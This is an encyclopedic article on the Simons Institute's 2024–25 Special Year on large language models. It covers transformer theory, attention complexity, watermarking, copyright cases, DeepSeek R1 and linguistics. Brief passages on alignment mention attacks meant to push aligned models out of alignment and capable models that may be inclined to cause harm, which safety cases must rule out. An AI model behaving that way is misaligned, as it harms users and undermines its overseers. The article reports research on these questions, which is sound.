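# The Simons Institute's Special Year on Large Language Models and Transformers, 2024–25

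## How the program was set up and who took part

The Special Year on Large Language Models and Transformers was a research program at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, part of the University of California, Berkeley. It ran in two parts, the first in autumn 2024 and the second from January to May 2025. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and can then write, answer questions and act through text. Nearly all LLMs use a network design called the transformer. The program brought together theorists of computation, linguists, neuroscientists and AI safety researchers to try to understand both. The institute and IVADO, a Montreal consortium for AI research and training, jointly organized and paid for the second part.

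Theoretical computer science studies what computers can and cannot do, and how much time and memory they need to do it. The institute opened on July 1, 2012 with a $60 million grant, according to the Simons Foundation's *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute* (2017). It has its own building, Calvin Lab, on the Berkeley campus. It mainly runs semester-long programs, usually two at a time. For each program, a small group of organizers brings in about 60 to 70 researchers for much of the semester, the younger ones often on research fellowships. Many more people come only for the week-long workshops. By 2017, more than a thousand scientists had visited, according to Weizmann USA, which supports Israel's Weizmann Institute.

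### What a transformer does, and why theorists took an interest

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, reduce the model to that single operation: an "autoregressive oracle" takes in a string and returns one token, sampled from a distribution that depends on the string. To write a paragraph, a program draws a token, adds it to the end of the string and calls the model again. The probability of a whole text is then a product, with each token's probability depending on everything before it:

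p(s₁ s₂ … sₙ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁)

In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in existing text. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(actual next token), where lower is better.

After the phrase "the keys to the cabinet", the next word should probably be "are" rather than "is", but only because of "keys", four words back. A transformer carries that information forward through a step called attention, which, as Jason Lee put it in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), lets information move between different parts of a sequence. Each position in the text holds a list of numbers, from which the network computes three more lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position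 and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. A small network then processes each position separately. Together, these steps make up one layer. A model stacks many layers, and the numbers at the last position in the top layer give the probabilities for the next token.

Each position in the text is compared with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Algorithms researchers often ask whether a method that needs less computation could do the same job.

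Complexity theorists are interested in the number of layers for a different reason. It stays fixed however long the input is, so a transformer performs the same number of sequential steps before producing each token. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) draws on proofs by William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and David Chiang that a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it answers at once or after a constant number of intermediate tokens. TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits with constant depth, polynomial size and gates that can take a majority vote.

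Deciding whether two points in a network are connected, given a list of its links, is a problem in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory. Theorists generally believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of L, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can solve the connectivity problem for networks of every size. This limit goes away if the model can first write out a long chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, because each token it writes becomes input for the next step. With a chain whose length grows polynomially with the size of the problem, a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm. Parts of the vague question of whether these models can reason are thus questions about circuit classes, which theorists had already studied for decades.

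Other theorists came to the field to work on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what people intend and value. A model that predicts text well isn't necessarily aligned, because the most likely continuation of a text may not be honest, safe or what the user wanted. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin recounts in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he spent about 25 years studying the powers and limits of quantum computers, then took a two-year leave to work on alignment at OpenAI. He then received a grant to build a university group that applies theoretical computer science to the problem.

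### From a week in 2023 to a full year

The institute had already held a workshop on large language models and transformers from August 14 to 18, 2023. Nuit Blanche (2023), a blog on machine learning and signal processing, has a copy of the program. Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, spoke on generalization, a trained model's ability to handle data it has not seen. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton presented a theory of how complex skills emerge in language models. The law professor Pamela Samuelson spoke about copyright, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind asked whether aligned models stay aligned under attack, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center discussed how to formalize explanations of what a network does. Aaronson spoke about watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in generated text that someone with a key can recognize.

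Most of the Special Year's themes were already on that list. At least seven of the 2023 speakers returned in spring 2025 to organize or speak at a workshop: Arora, Yejin Choi, Surya Ganguli, Jitendra Malik, Steven Piantadosi, Sasha Rush and Jacob Steinhardt.

Nine weeks after the workshop ended, Sandy Irani, the institute's associate director, sent out a call for research fellows, *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Summer 2024, Fall 2024, and Spring 2025* (2023). It announced a "special year" on large language models and transformers and set a deadline of December 1, 2023. Candidates had to apply separately for fall and spring, so the two semesters could have quite different participants. The call also announced a program on generalization for fall 2024. The two subjects overlap a good deal, so some of the work visitors did that fall is hard to credit to one program or the other.

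Part 1 opened with a boot camp, the institute's name for a week of introductory lectures. One of them, on September 5, was Ganguli's *On large language models and transformers* (2024), which approached the models from the perspectives of physics, neuroscience and theory.

IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers*, the public page for the spring semester, gives the fullest statement of the questions the organizers wanted answered. One group of questions treats transformers as models of computation, and includes the search for algorithms that would make the computation needed for training grow close to linearly with the length of the input. Another concerns scaling laws, which describe how cross-entropy loss falls regularly as the model, its training data and computing power grow. The organizers hoped these laws might help explain why complex skills appear in larger models. That is a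 harder problem, because a smooth fall in loss alone is not enough to predict when a model will learn to do arithmetic.

Another area was language and the brain, including whether LLMs offer a new way to think about grammar and meaning, whether their lists of numbers are useful models of neural activity, and what they imply about the essential ingredients of human intelligence. Under alignment and trust, IVADO asked whether anyone can know that a model will do what its makers intend, and whether anyone can identify with certainty why it gave a particular answer (the problem of interpretability). It also listed destructive uses, the protection of data from adversaries, and bias. The last area was law and regulation.

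### Organizers and workshops

An eight-person committee ran the spring semester. Four members came from the theory side: Boaz Barak of Harvard, Surbhi Goel of the University of Pennsylvania, and Shafi Goldwasser and Umesh Vazirani of Berkeley. Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had become the institute's director in January 2018. The other four work mainly on machine learning and language: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a deep learning pioneer, Turing Award winner and scientific director of IVADO; Siva Reddy of McGill University; Yejin Choi of Nvidia; and Sasha Rush of Cornell. Goel is a Schmidt Sciences research fellow, and the organization's profile of her, *Surbhi Goel*, credits her with organizing the Special Year without specifying a semester.

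Each workshop also had organizers of its own, some from outside the committee.

| Workshop | Dates in 2025 | Organizers | Talks on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience | February 3–7 | Yejin Choi (Nvidia), Umesh Vazirani (Simons Institute, UC Berkeley), Surya Ganguli (Stanford), Jitendra Malik and Steven Piantadosi (both UC Berkeley) | 21 |
| The Future of Language Models and Transformers | March 31 – April 4 | Sasha Rush (Cornell, chair), Swabha Swayamdipta (University of Southern California) | 21 |
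| Safety-Guaranteed LLMs | April 14–18 | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Siva Reddy (McGill), Sasha Rush (Cornell), Umesh Vazirani (Simons Institute, UC Berkeley) | 23 |

The workshops kept nearly the same format, with four or five talks a day in hour-long slots, long breaks and a panel discussion, but IVADO's share of the speakers varied. The agenda in IVADO's *LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience* includes no speakers from IVADO or any other Canadian institution, and the one in IVADO's *The Future of Language Models and Transformers* includes only Reddy. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* lists six IVADO speakers, including Bengio, who gave the Simons Institute's Richard M. Karp Distinguished Lecture that week. On this evidence, the safety workshop had the strongest Canadian presence of the year, among both speakers and organizers.

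### Money, fellows and visitors

The Simons Institute and IVADO co-organized and co-funded the spring semester, according to Danilo Bzdok, a McGill professor and IVADO's scientific co-director, in *AI Meets Neuroscience* (2025), a report on the February workshop. The Canada First Research Excellence Fund, a federal program, also appears among the semester's partners. When registration opened in November 2024, IVADO (2024) planned to send 8 to 10 researchers and students from Canadian universities to Berkeley as long-term visitors.

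Far more people could come for a single week. IVADO offered travel grants of 3,000 Canadian dollars per workshop to researchers in LLMs or a related field who worked or studied at a Canadian university. Doctoral students, postdocs and other early-career researchers had priority. The grants ran out. IVADO sponsored a delegation of 32 professors and students for the April workshop, according to its *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025).

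Acknowledgments in research papers identify some of the people who were in Berkeley. Enric Boix-Adserà, of MIT and Harvard, held a research fellowship at the Special Year and began *Let Me Think!* there. Three co-authors, Parsa Mirtaheri, Ezra Edelman and Eran Malach, were visiting the institute when the work started. Swayamdipta, who also organized a workshop, and Matthew Finlayson did part of the research for *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) while visiting the institute, though the acknowledgment gives no dates and does not mention the Special Year.

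Visitors also had access to computing power, which matters because even theory papers in the field now tend to include experiments. Botta and colleagues thank the Simons Foundation and Google for sponsoring computing for them "and other program visitors". Matus Telgarsky and New York University's IT staff managed the computing. The acknowledgment does not name the program, and since the paper came out in February 2025, it is as likely to mean the autumn program on generalization as the Special Year.

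### Streaming and recordings

People could follow the talks online without travelling to Berkeley. Those who registered for a spring workshop received a link to a playlist that carried the livestream and gave them immediate access to the recordings. IVADO asked them not to share the link until the institute had released the recordings publicly on SimonsTV, its video service, about 12 to 15 days after the workshop. The institute also posts talks on YouTube. Seating at Calvin Lab was first come, first served, and an overflow room showed the stream if the auditorium filled up.

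The Simons Institute held an evening panel for the general public on April 2, 2025, during the second spring workshop. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy moderated, and the panelists were three of the workshop's speakers: Dileep George of Google DeepMind, Azalia Mirhoseini of Stanford, and Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington and Meta. They discussed why LLMs had surprised even researchers in the field and whether such models could lead to artificial general intelligence. The institute's recording is titled *The Move Toward AGI* (2025). Admission was free, according to Funcheap's event listing, *Why Large Language Models Surprised Almost Everyone, and What's Coming Next*, but there was no livestream, and people who could not get to Berkeley had to wait several days for the video.

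## Autumn 2024: how transformers compute, and how to trace and license their text

The autumn boot camp also had lectures by Ankur Moitra of MIT and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto. Grosse asked how anyone could rule out catastrophic harm from models whose abilities keep improving. According to the abstract in the online course directory Class Central, under *LLM Safety, Alignment, and Generalization*, he answered that developers will need to make affirmative safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The developer has the burden of proof, so a failure to find problems isn't enough.

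A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do much damage. That argument no longer works once the model can make and carry out complex plans by itself. The developer then has to show that the model isn't inclined to cause harm, which is why Grosse wanted a science of how training data shapes a model's beliefs and motives.

Aaronson has since described alignment as a problem of generalization too. Any model that a reputable company releases will already have behaved well in tests, so the concern is how it behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained and tested on. The learning theory of the 1980s explains why a model does well on new examples of the same kind as its training data, but theorists have no comparable explanation for examples of a different kind. Aaronson suggests only starting points for finding one, such as sparsity.

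### Learning a language from the prompt

An LLM given a few English sentences with their Spanish translations can often translate the next sentence without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Ekin Akyürek of MIT spoke about it at the workshop on transformers as a computational model, according to Class Central's *Towards Understanding Modern Alchemy*. The talk drew on an experiment from *In-Context Language Learning*, which Akyürek, Wang and colleagues published in January 2024.

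They built small artificial languages from random finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a few states and labeled arrows between them, and following the arrows at random produces a string of symbols. Each automaton had 4 to 12 states, with up to four arrows leaving each state. A model saw 10 to 20 strings from a single automaton, each up to 50 symbols long, and had to predict each next symbol. The test automata never appeared in training, so the model had to work out each language from the prompt.

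The team compared ten kinds of network. Transformers clearly beat recurrent models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at all of it, and convolutional models, which apply a fixed filter along the text. Most of the other networks did worse than counting which symbols tend to follow which, unless they had a lot of training data. No design could do the task with a single layer.

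The transformers seem to have been counting too. In one with eight layers, attention in layers 2 and 3 went to the previous symbol, so each position held information about the two symbols before it. Layer 5 then attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two. For example, if the text ended in "nh", it attended to whatever had followed "nh" before. The authors call this an n-gram head, after the n-gram, a run of n symbols.

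A large transformer's predictions were also closer to those of a model that counts three-symbol sequences than to the automaton's true probabilities. The average distance was 0.21 from the counting model and 0.36 from the automaton, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. So the transformer could do well without fully reconstructing the automaton.

Akyürek and colleagues then built n-gram heads into other networks. The table gives results for two recurrent designs, RetNet and GLA, after training on 2,500 problems. Accuracy is the share of predictions that the language allows. The last two columns are for separate 340-million-parameter models trained on ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

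| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy with n-gram heads | Perplexity | Perplexity with n-gram heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6% | not reported | 16.96 | 15.82 |
| RetNet | 80.0% | 94.0% | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| GLA | 52.6% | 94.6% | 15.65 | 15.24 |

With the added heads, both recurrent networks overtook the transformer in accuracy. Even without the heads, the transformer was the worst of the three on ordinary text, so its large lead on artificial languages didn't carry over at this size.

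That fits fairly well with the view of Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, an open research group, who argued at the same workshop that there is nothing inherently special about the transformer. According to the abstract in Class Central's *Transformers as a Computational Model*, she credits the "transformer revolution" with changing how people develop machine learning systems. Akyürek's results suggest that what helped was a particular operation, looking up earlier matches, which engineers can add to other designs. They don't settle the matter, since 340 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

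### Seven theories put to the test

The workshop's larger question was which tasks transformers can do at all. Theorists have proposed several answers, including the circuit class TC⁰. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) worked out what seven theories predict for a common set of tasks, then tested those predictions. They trained small transformers from scratch and checked whether these could learn each task, and whether models trained on inputs of up to 32 items also worked on inputs of up to 256. They also gave most of the tasks to five existing LLMs, with reasoning switched off because the theories cover only a single pass through the network.

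| Theory | How it pictures a transformer | Correct on learning (of 19) | Correct on longer inputs (of 16) | Correct on LLMs (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head looks at exactly one position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | A shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that can take a majority vote | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | A program that counts earlier positions with some property | 16 | 13 | 12 |
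| MPC | Many machines that exchange messages in rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | A narrow channel from earlier text to later text | 12 | 8 | 8 |

The remaining theory concerns how much the answer changes when one input bit flips. It applies to only nine of the tasks, and its predictions about learning were correct for six of them.

None of the theories fits all the results. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy, partly because proving that some transformer can do a task doesn't guarantee that training will find that transformer. According to TC⁰ and MPC, 17 of the 19 tasks are easy, but small transformers failed to learn many of them. A prediction can also be right for the wrong reason. Transformers can't express parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, according to several theories. The small transformers did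 fail at parity, but they couldn't even fit their training examples, which suggests a problem with training.

C-RASP has the best score, but it misses the operation at the center of Akyürek's experiment, which is finding an earlier match and reporting what followed it. C-RASP programs can count but can't look something up by its content, so C-RASP predicts that transformers will fail at this task. Small transformers learned to do it, and kept doing it on longer inputs.

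### Does attention need quadratic time?

In *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022), Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved that attention's running time must grow roughly with the square of the text's length, even for approximate answers, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most k variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to SETH, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which every algorithm needs at least 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

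A problem called Orthogonal Vectors connects k-SAT to attention. Given two lists of N vectors made of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether some vector in one list has a dot product of zero with some vector in the other. A k-SAT problem can be converted to this form by splitting its n variables into two halves and listing all 2^(n/2) ways to set each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per condition, which is 0 if the setting satisfies the condition and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors, one from each list, have a dot product of zero exactly when every condition is satisfied by at least one half. Since N = 2^(n/2), an algorithm that solved Orthogonal Vectors in N^(2−δ) steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^((1−δ/2)n) steps, contradicting SETH.

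Attention, in turn, can solve Orthogonal Vectors. Huang and Chen (2026) give a short argument for the main step in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*. They use one list of vectors as the queries and the other, with its signs flipped, as both the keys and the values. Every score is then zero or negative, and a query's highest score is zero only if the query is orthogonal to a vector in the other list. The dot product of a query with attention's output is a weighted average of that query's scores. Multiplying the queries by a factor proportional to log N brings this average so close to the highest score that rounding recovers that score exactly.

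In October 2024, *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* extended the argument to whole tasks, such as finding the most similar pair in a collection of documents. If SETH holds, no model that runs in substantially less than quadratic time can do these tasks, whatever its design or training. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) and *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) also relied on SETH.

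SETH later turned out to be false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm for k-SAT whose running time, for any fixed k, grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. The main factor in that running time is 2^O(n log log n / √log n), according to the theorist Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a separate refutation, based on a core algorithm that an internal Claude model found on October 16 without human input.

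This doesn't make attention any faster. The proofs showed that fast attention would give a fast k-SAT algorithm, and nobody knows how to prove the converse. The conjecture that Orthogonal Vectors needs nearly quadratic time is still open, as Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. The lower bounds for attention can start from that conjecture instead, as Huang and Chen's does. Chukhin also gave the conjecture some unconditional support by proving that circuits of any fixed depth need nearly N² gates to solve the problem when the vectors' length is a large enough power of log N. General algorithms are far less restricted than such circuits, though, and a similar conjecture about 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, was also refuted in October 2026 by an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps.

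Little has changed in practice so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store. Huang and Chen have a faster method for attention when the lists of numbers it compares are very short. With two or three numbers per list, the time grows almost linearly with the length of the text. But with 64, a common size in real models, their formula has the time growing as the length to the power of about 1.94, hardly better than 2.

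### A watermark that keeps the model's probabilities

The workshop on alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright dealt with what happens to text after a model produces it. Aaronson devised a watermark at OpenAI before ChatGPT came out. It replaces the randomness in an LLM's choice of tokens with numbers that look random but that anyone with the secret key can recompute.

The model gives each candidate token i a probability pᵢ, and a function of the key and the last few tokens gives it a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The program picks the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ). For example, if three tokens have p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and r = (0.6, 0.9, 0.1), their scores are 0.6² = 0.36, 0.9^(3.33) ≈ 0.70 and 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. The program picks the second token, even though the first was more likely.

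Over many draws, each token still comes up exactly as often as the model intended. To see why, take logarithms: picking the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same as picking the smallest Tᵢ = −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. If rᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that Tᵢ exceeds t is e^(−pᵢt). Each Tᵢ therefore behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at rate pᵢ, and the chance that alarm i rings first is

∫₀^∞ pᵢ e^(−pᵢt) · ∏_{j≠i} e^(−pⱼt) dt = ∫₀^∞ pᵢ e^(−t) dt = pᵢ,

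because the probabilities add up to one.

The detector requires the key and the text, but not the model. For each token it recomputes r and adds −ln(1 − r) to a running score. In text unrelated to the key, r is uniform and each token adds 1 on average, so 400 tokens score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have r close to 1. If the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step, each token adds 1.5 on average and the total is about 600, which is ten standard deviations higher and too far to be chance. If the model was certain of every token, r doesn't affect the choice, so there is no watermark to detect.

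The obstacles to using it have been partly commercial. Aaronson's workshop talk, which Class Central lists as *Watermarking LLM Outputs*, covered technical and political challenges. Aaronson wrote in late 2025 that OpenAI never deployed the scheme, partly because it worried that customers would dislike it and move to a competitor. Google DeepMind uses a very similar scheme in Gemini, as part of a system called SynthID. But people have to apply for access to SynthID's detector, and Google had granted it sparingly, so the teachers who keep asking Aaronson for a way to spot AI-written essays mostly can't use it.

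### Undetectable marks and edited text

Aaronson's scheme preserves the probabilities of any single choice, but the same few tokens always lead to the same r, so someone comparing many outputs might notice the repetition. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir therefore defined a stricter standard, undetectability, which requires that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even given many outputs.

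Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, use a simpler, statistical version, in which watermarked text has exactly the same distribution as ordinary text. They also require completeness, meaning that the detector recognizes marked text when it has the key, and soundness, meaning that it almost never flags text written independently of the key, which protects people from false accusations.

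Their method meets all three under mild assumptions. At each step it randomly colors half the vocabulary green and half red, then shifts some probability from red tokens to green ones. Averaged over the colorings, every token keeps its original probability. The detector flags text with too many green tokens. For a 400-token text, the threshold must be about 59% green to keep false alarms below one in a thousand. Detection of marked text is guaranteed only for much longer texts, starting at around 22,000 tokens if the most likely token has a probability of one half on average. The key also has to be as long as the text, with a new coloring for every token.

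People edit text, so a useful watermark has to survive some changes. Noah Golowich of MIT presented work with Moitra on a watermark that is undetectable in the cryptographic sense and also robust to edits. According to Class Central's *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks*, it provably tolerates insertions, deletions and substitutions affecting a constant fraction of the text, even when an adversary chooses them. It relies on weaker computational assumptions than earlier schemes but needs a large vocabulary. In the talk covered by Class Central's *Distortion-Free Mechanisms for Language Model Provenance*, Rohith Kuditipudi of Stanford also described a watermark that survives edits to a constant fraction of the text, along with tests for whether two models were trained independently.

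Other methods can establish where text came from without marking it. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* uses the order in which a model ranks its vocabulary. A model computes the scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orderings, and almost certainly no other model shares them. Finding weights that reproduce a given set of orderings is NP-hard. If someone posts what they say are a company's stolen weights, an investigator could expose a fake by checking them against rankings from the company's own service. The signature can't show a teacher who wrote an essay, and it is fragile. In one test, a single further training step left the updated model unable to produce any of the earlier full rankings.

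### Copyright, in court and as a definition

Pamela Samuelson of UC Berkeley, who had also spoken in 2023, told the workshop about thirty pending lawsuits over training on copyrighted works. The developers mainly relied on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a license. Samuelson thought existing precedents might support them less than they hoped, according to Class Central's *Will Copyright Derail Generative AI Technologies?*. Courts could award very large damages or order companies to destroy their models. She also warned about effects on academic research, which courts had tended to overlook.

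Courts have since ruled both ways. In June 2025 two California judges ruled for AI companies on fair use, though one of them said that copying works to train AI will often be illegal, as The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). Samuelson was right about the size of the sums at stake, but the largest, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, resolved separate claims over how the company had obtained pirated books. It received final approval in July 2026. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of court cases to train a competing legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the main question is still open. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The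 Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026).

Computer scientists can say more about whether a model's output will copy a work than about whether fair use allows a company to train on it. At the workshop, Yangsibo Huang of Google discussed technical questions including how to measure the risk of copying, how well countermeasures work and how to pay copyright owners when a model infringes, according to Class Central's *Open Technical Questions in Generative AI Copyright and Risk Mitigation*.

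Aloni Cohen of the University of Chicago later proposed a formal guarantee against copying in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025). An earlier definition, by Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak, required a model's outputs to stay close to those of a model that had never had access to the protected work. Cohen showed that a model can meet this requirement and still let a user extract the work word for word. His own definition is based on the clean room, a practice in which engineers build a product without seeing the original. Under it, a user is blameless if they would be very unlikely to copy the work when using a model trained without it. The guarantee is that a blameless user is also unlikely to copy the work when using the real model.

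Differential privacy, a standard from research on personal data, can provide this. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one item of data barely changes the probability of any outcome:

P(outcome with the item) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome without it) + δ.

Suppose the item is a poem and the outcome is that the user ends up with a copy of it. If the chance in the clean room is one in a million and ε = 1, the chance with the real model is at most about 2.7 in a million, plus δ. The argument works only if removing one item removes the poem entirely, so Cohen requires a "golden" dataset, in which no more than one item derives from any protected work. Text from the web rarely meets this requirement. A famous poem appears on thousands of pages, and with fifty copies in the data the factor grows from e^ε to e^(50ε), which at ε = 1 is too large to guarantee anything.

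## February to early April 2025: language, the brain and reasoning models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, two weeks before the first spring workshop opened. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and reasoning tests, and anyone could download its weights. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, according to *Three takeaways from DeepSeek's big week*. Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The workshop was about language and the brain, but on its first afternoon Sasha Rush gave a talk titled "How DeepSeek changes the LLM story". Participants also compared R1 with its Western competitors, though Bzdok wrote afterwards that it was still unclear how the costs compared.

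### Training a model to reason

DeepSeek started from V3, an LLM with 671 billion parameters, and trained it with a form of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and fixed rules score them. These rules include comparing the final answer with the known one and running the code, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1. Training then makes attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If right attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. Longer reasoning tends to produce more right answers, so training favors it, even though nobody tells the model how long to think.

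The first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025). Taking the most common of many answers raised the score to 86.7%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning to train on, and later added a round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

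The method also worked at a smaller scale than DeepSeek's. Within days, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used it with 8,000 problems to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3%. The method requires an easy way to check answers, and Mercer and colleagues wondered whether it would work for tasks like writing stories.

### Do LLMs model human language?

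In 1957 Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although the simple statistical models of the time couldn't distinguish it from a jumble of words. Many linguists concluded that statistics about strings of words can't explain grammar. Speakers at the workshop returned to this argument and disagreed about whether LLMs capture something real about language or only approximate sequences of text.

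Kyle Mahowald of the University of Texas at Austin spoke on the second day. The talk shared its title with *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), an article by Mahowald and Richard Futrell. The article rejects the extreme views that LLMs can teach linguists nothing and that they make linguistic theory unnecessary.

Futrell (2026) updates Chomsky's example. GPT-2, an early LLM, gives "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and the same words in reverse order about 2⁻⁹³, so the grammatical version is about eight times as likely. The comparison is informative because the two strings contain the same words. In general, a short ungrammatical string can easily be more likely than a long grammatical sentence, so probability isn't the same as grammaticality.

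*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2026 with 25 commentaries. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald reject the inference that a model trained on strings can represent only statistics about strings, since people learn language from sound and represent much more than sound patterns.

In one of their examples, English speakers turn "The bird that can sing has flown" into a question by moving "has", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A network that followed word order alone would move "can", the first auxiliary. In a 2018 experiment, recurrent networks learned the word-order rule. Later researchers trained models on the same data with a different objective, and these learned the rule based on sentence structure. So training on strings doesn't by itself determine which rule a network learns.

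Some critics hold models to a high standard. In one test, models had to suppose that "glart" is both a kind of alien and a verb for pleasing, then judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald weren't sure how to answer this themselves, though Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer. Gary Lupyan agrees with Futrell and Mahowald, as the title of his 2025 paper, *Large language models have learned to use language*, suggests.

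Philip Resnik made a more serious objection, arguing that a model may match human behavior without using the same process. *LLMs are not children*, by Lidz and Howitt, finds that LLMs explain less than formal theory does about how children acquire language. Futrell and Mahowald agree that linguistic theory still gives the best account of what speakers know, and want to use LLMs as model systems, roughly as vision scientists use neural networks. The evidence supports that modest position, because it shows that a network can learn a good deal of grammar from text but doesn't show how children learn it.

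Children also need far less data than language models. A child hears about 100 million words by early adolescence, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. Alex Warstadt of UC San Diego spoke after Mahowald on babies and language models as the only known language learners. He had helped start the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on no more than 100 million words. A model that succeeds under that limit is much better evidence about what a child could learn from speech alone than one trained on trillions. Futrell and Mahowald want more such studies, and warn against treating the size of today's models as a permanent limit on the research.

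Evelina Fedorenko of MIT and Anna Ivanova of Georgia Tech discussed how language relates to thought. Fedorenko's brain-imaging research has found that the regions that process language respond little when people do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people who have lost most of their language to a stroke can still do both. Ivanova, Mahowald, Fedorenko and colleagues draw a similar distinction for LLMs between formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence, which is using language to reason and act in the world. They found that LLMs were much better at formal competence.

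R1 is fairly consistent with this view. V3 was already fluent from predicting text, but it became good at contest mathematics only after a different kind of training. That doesn't mean the two abilities occupy separate parts of the network, as they seem to in the brain.

### Why a well-trained model makes things up

Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech spoke on the last day about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that LLMs produce. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a well-trained model will produce some hallucinations even if its training text contains no errors. The proof applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a rule.

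It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.

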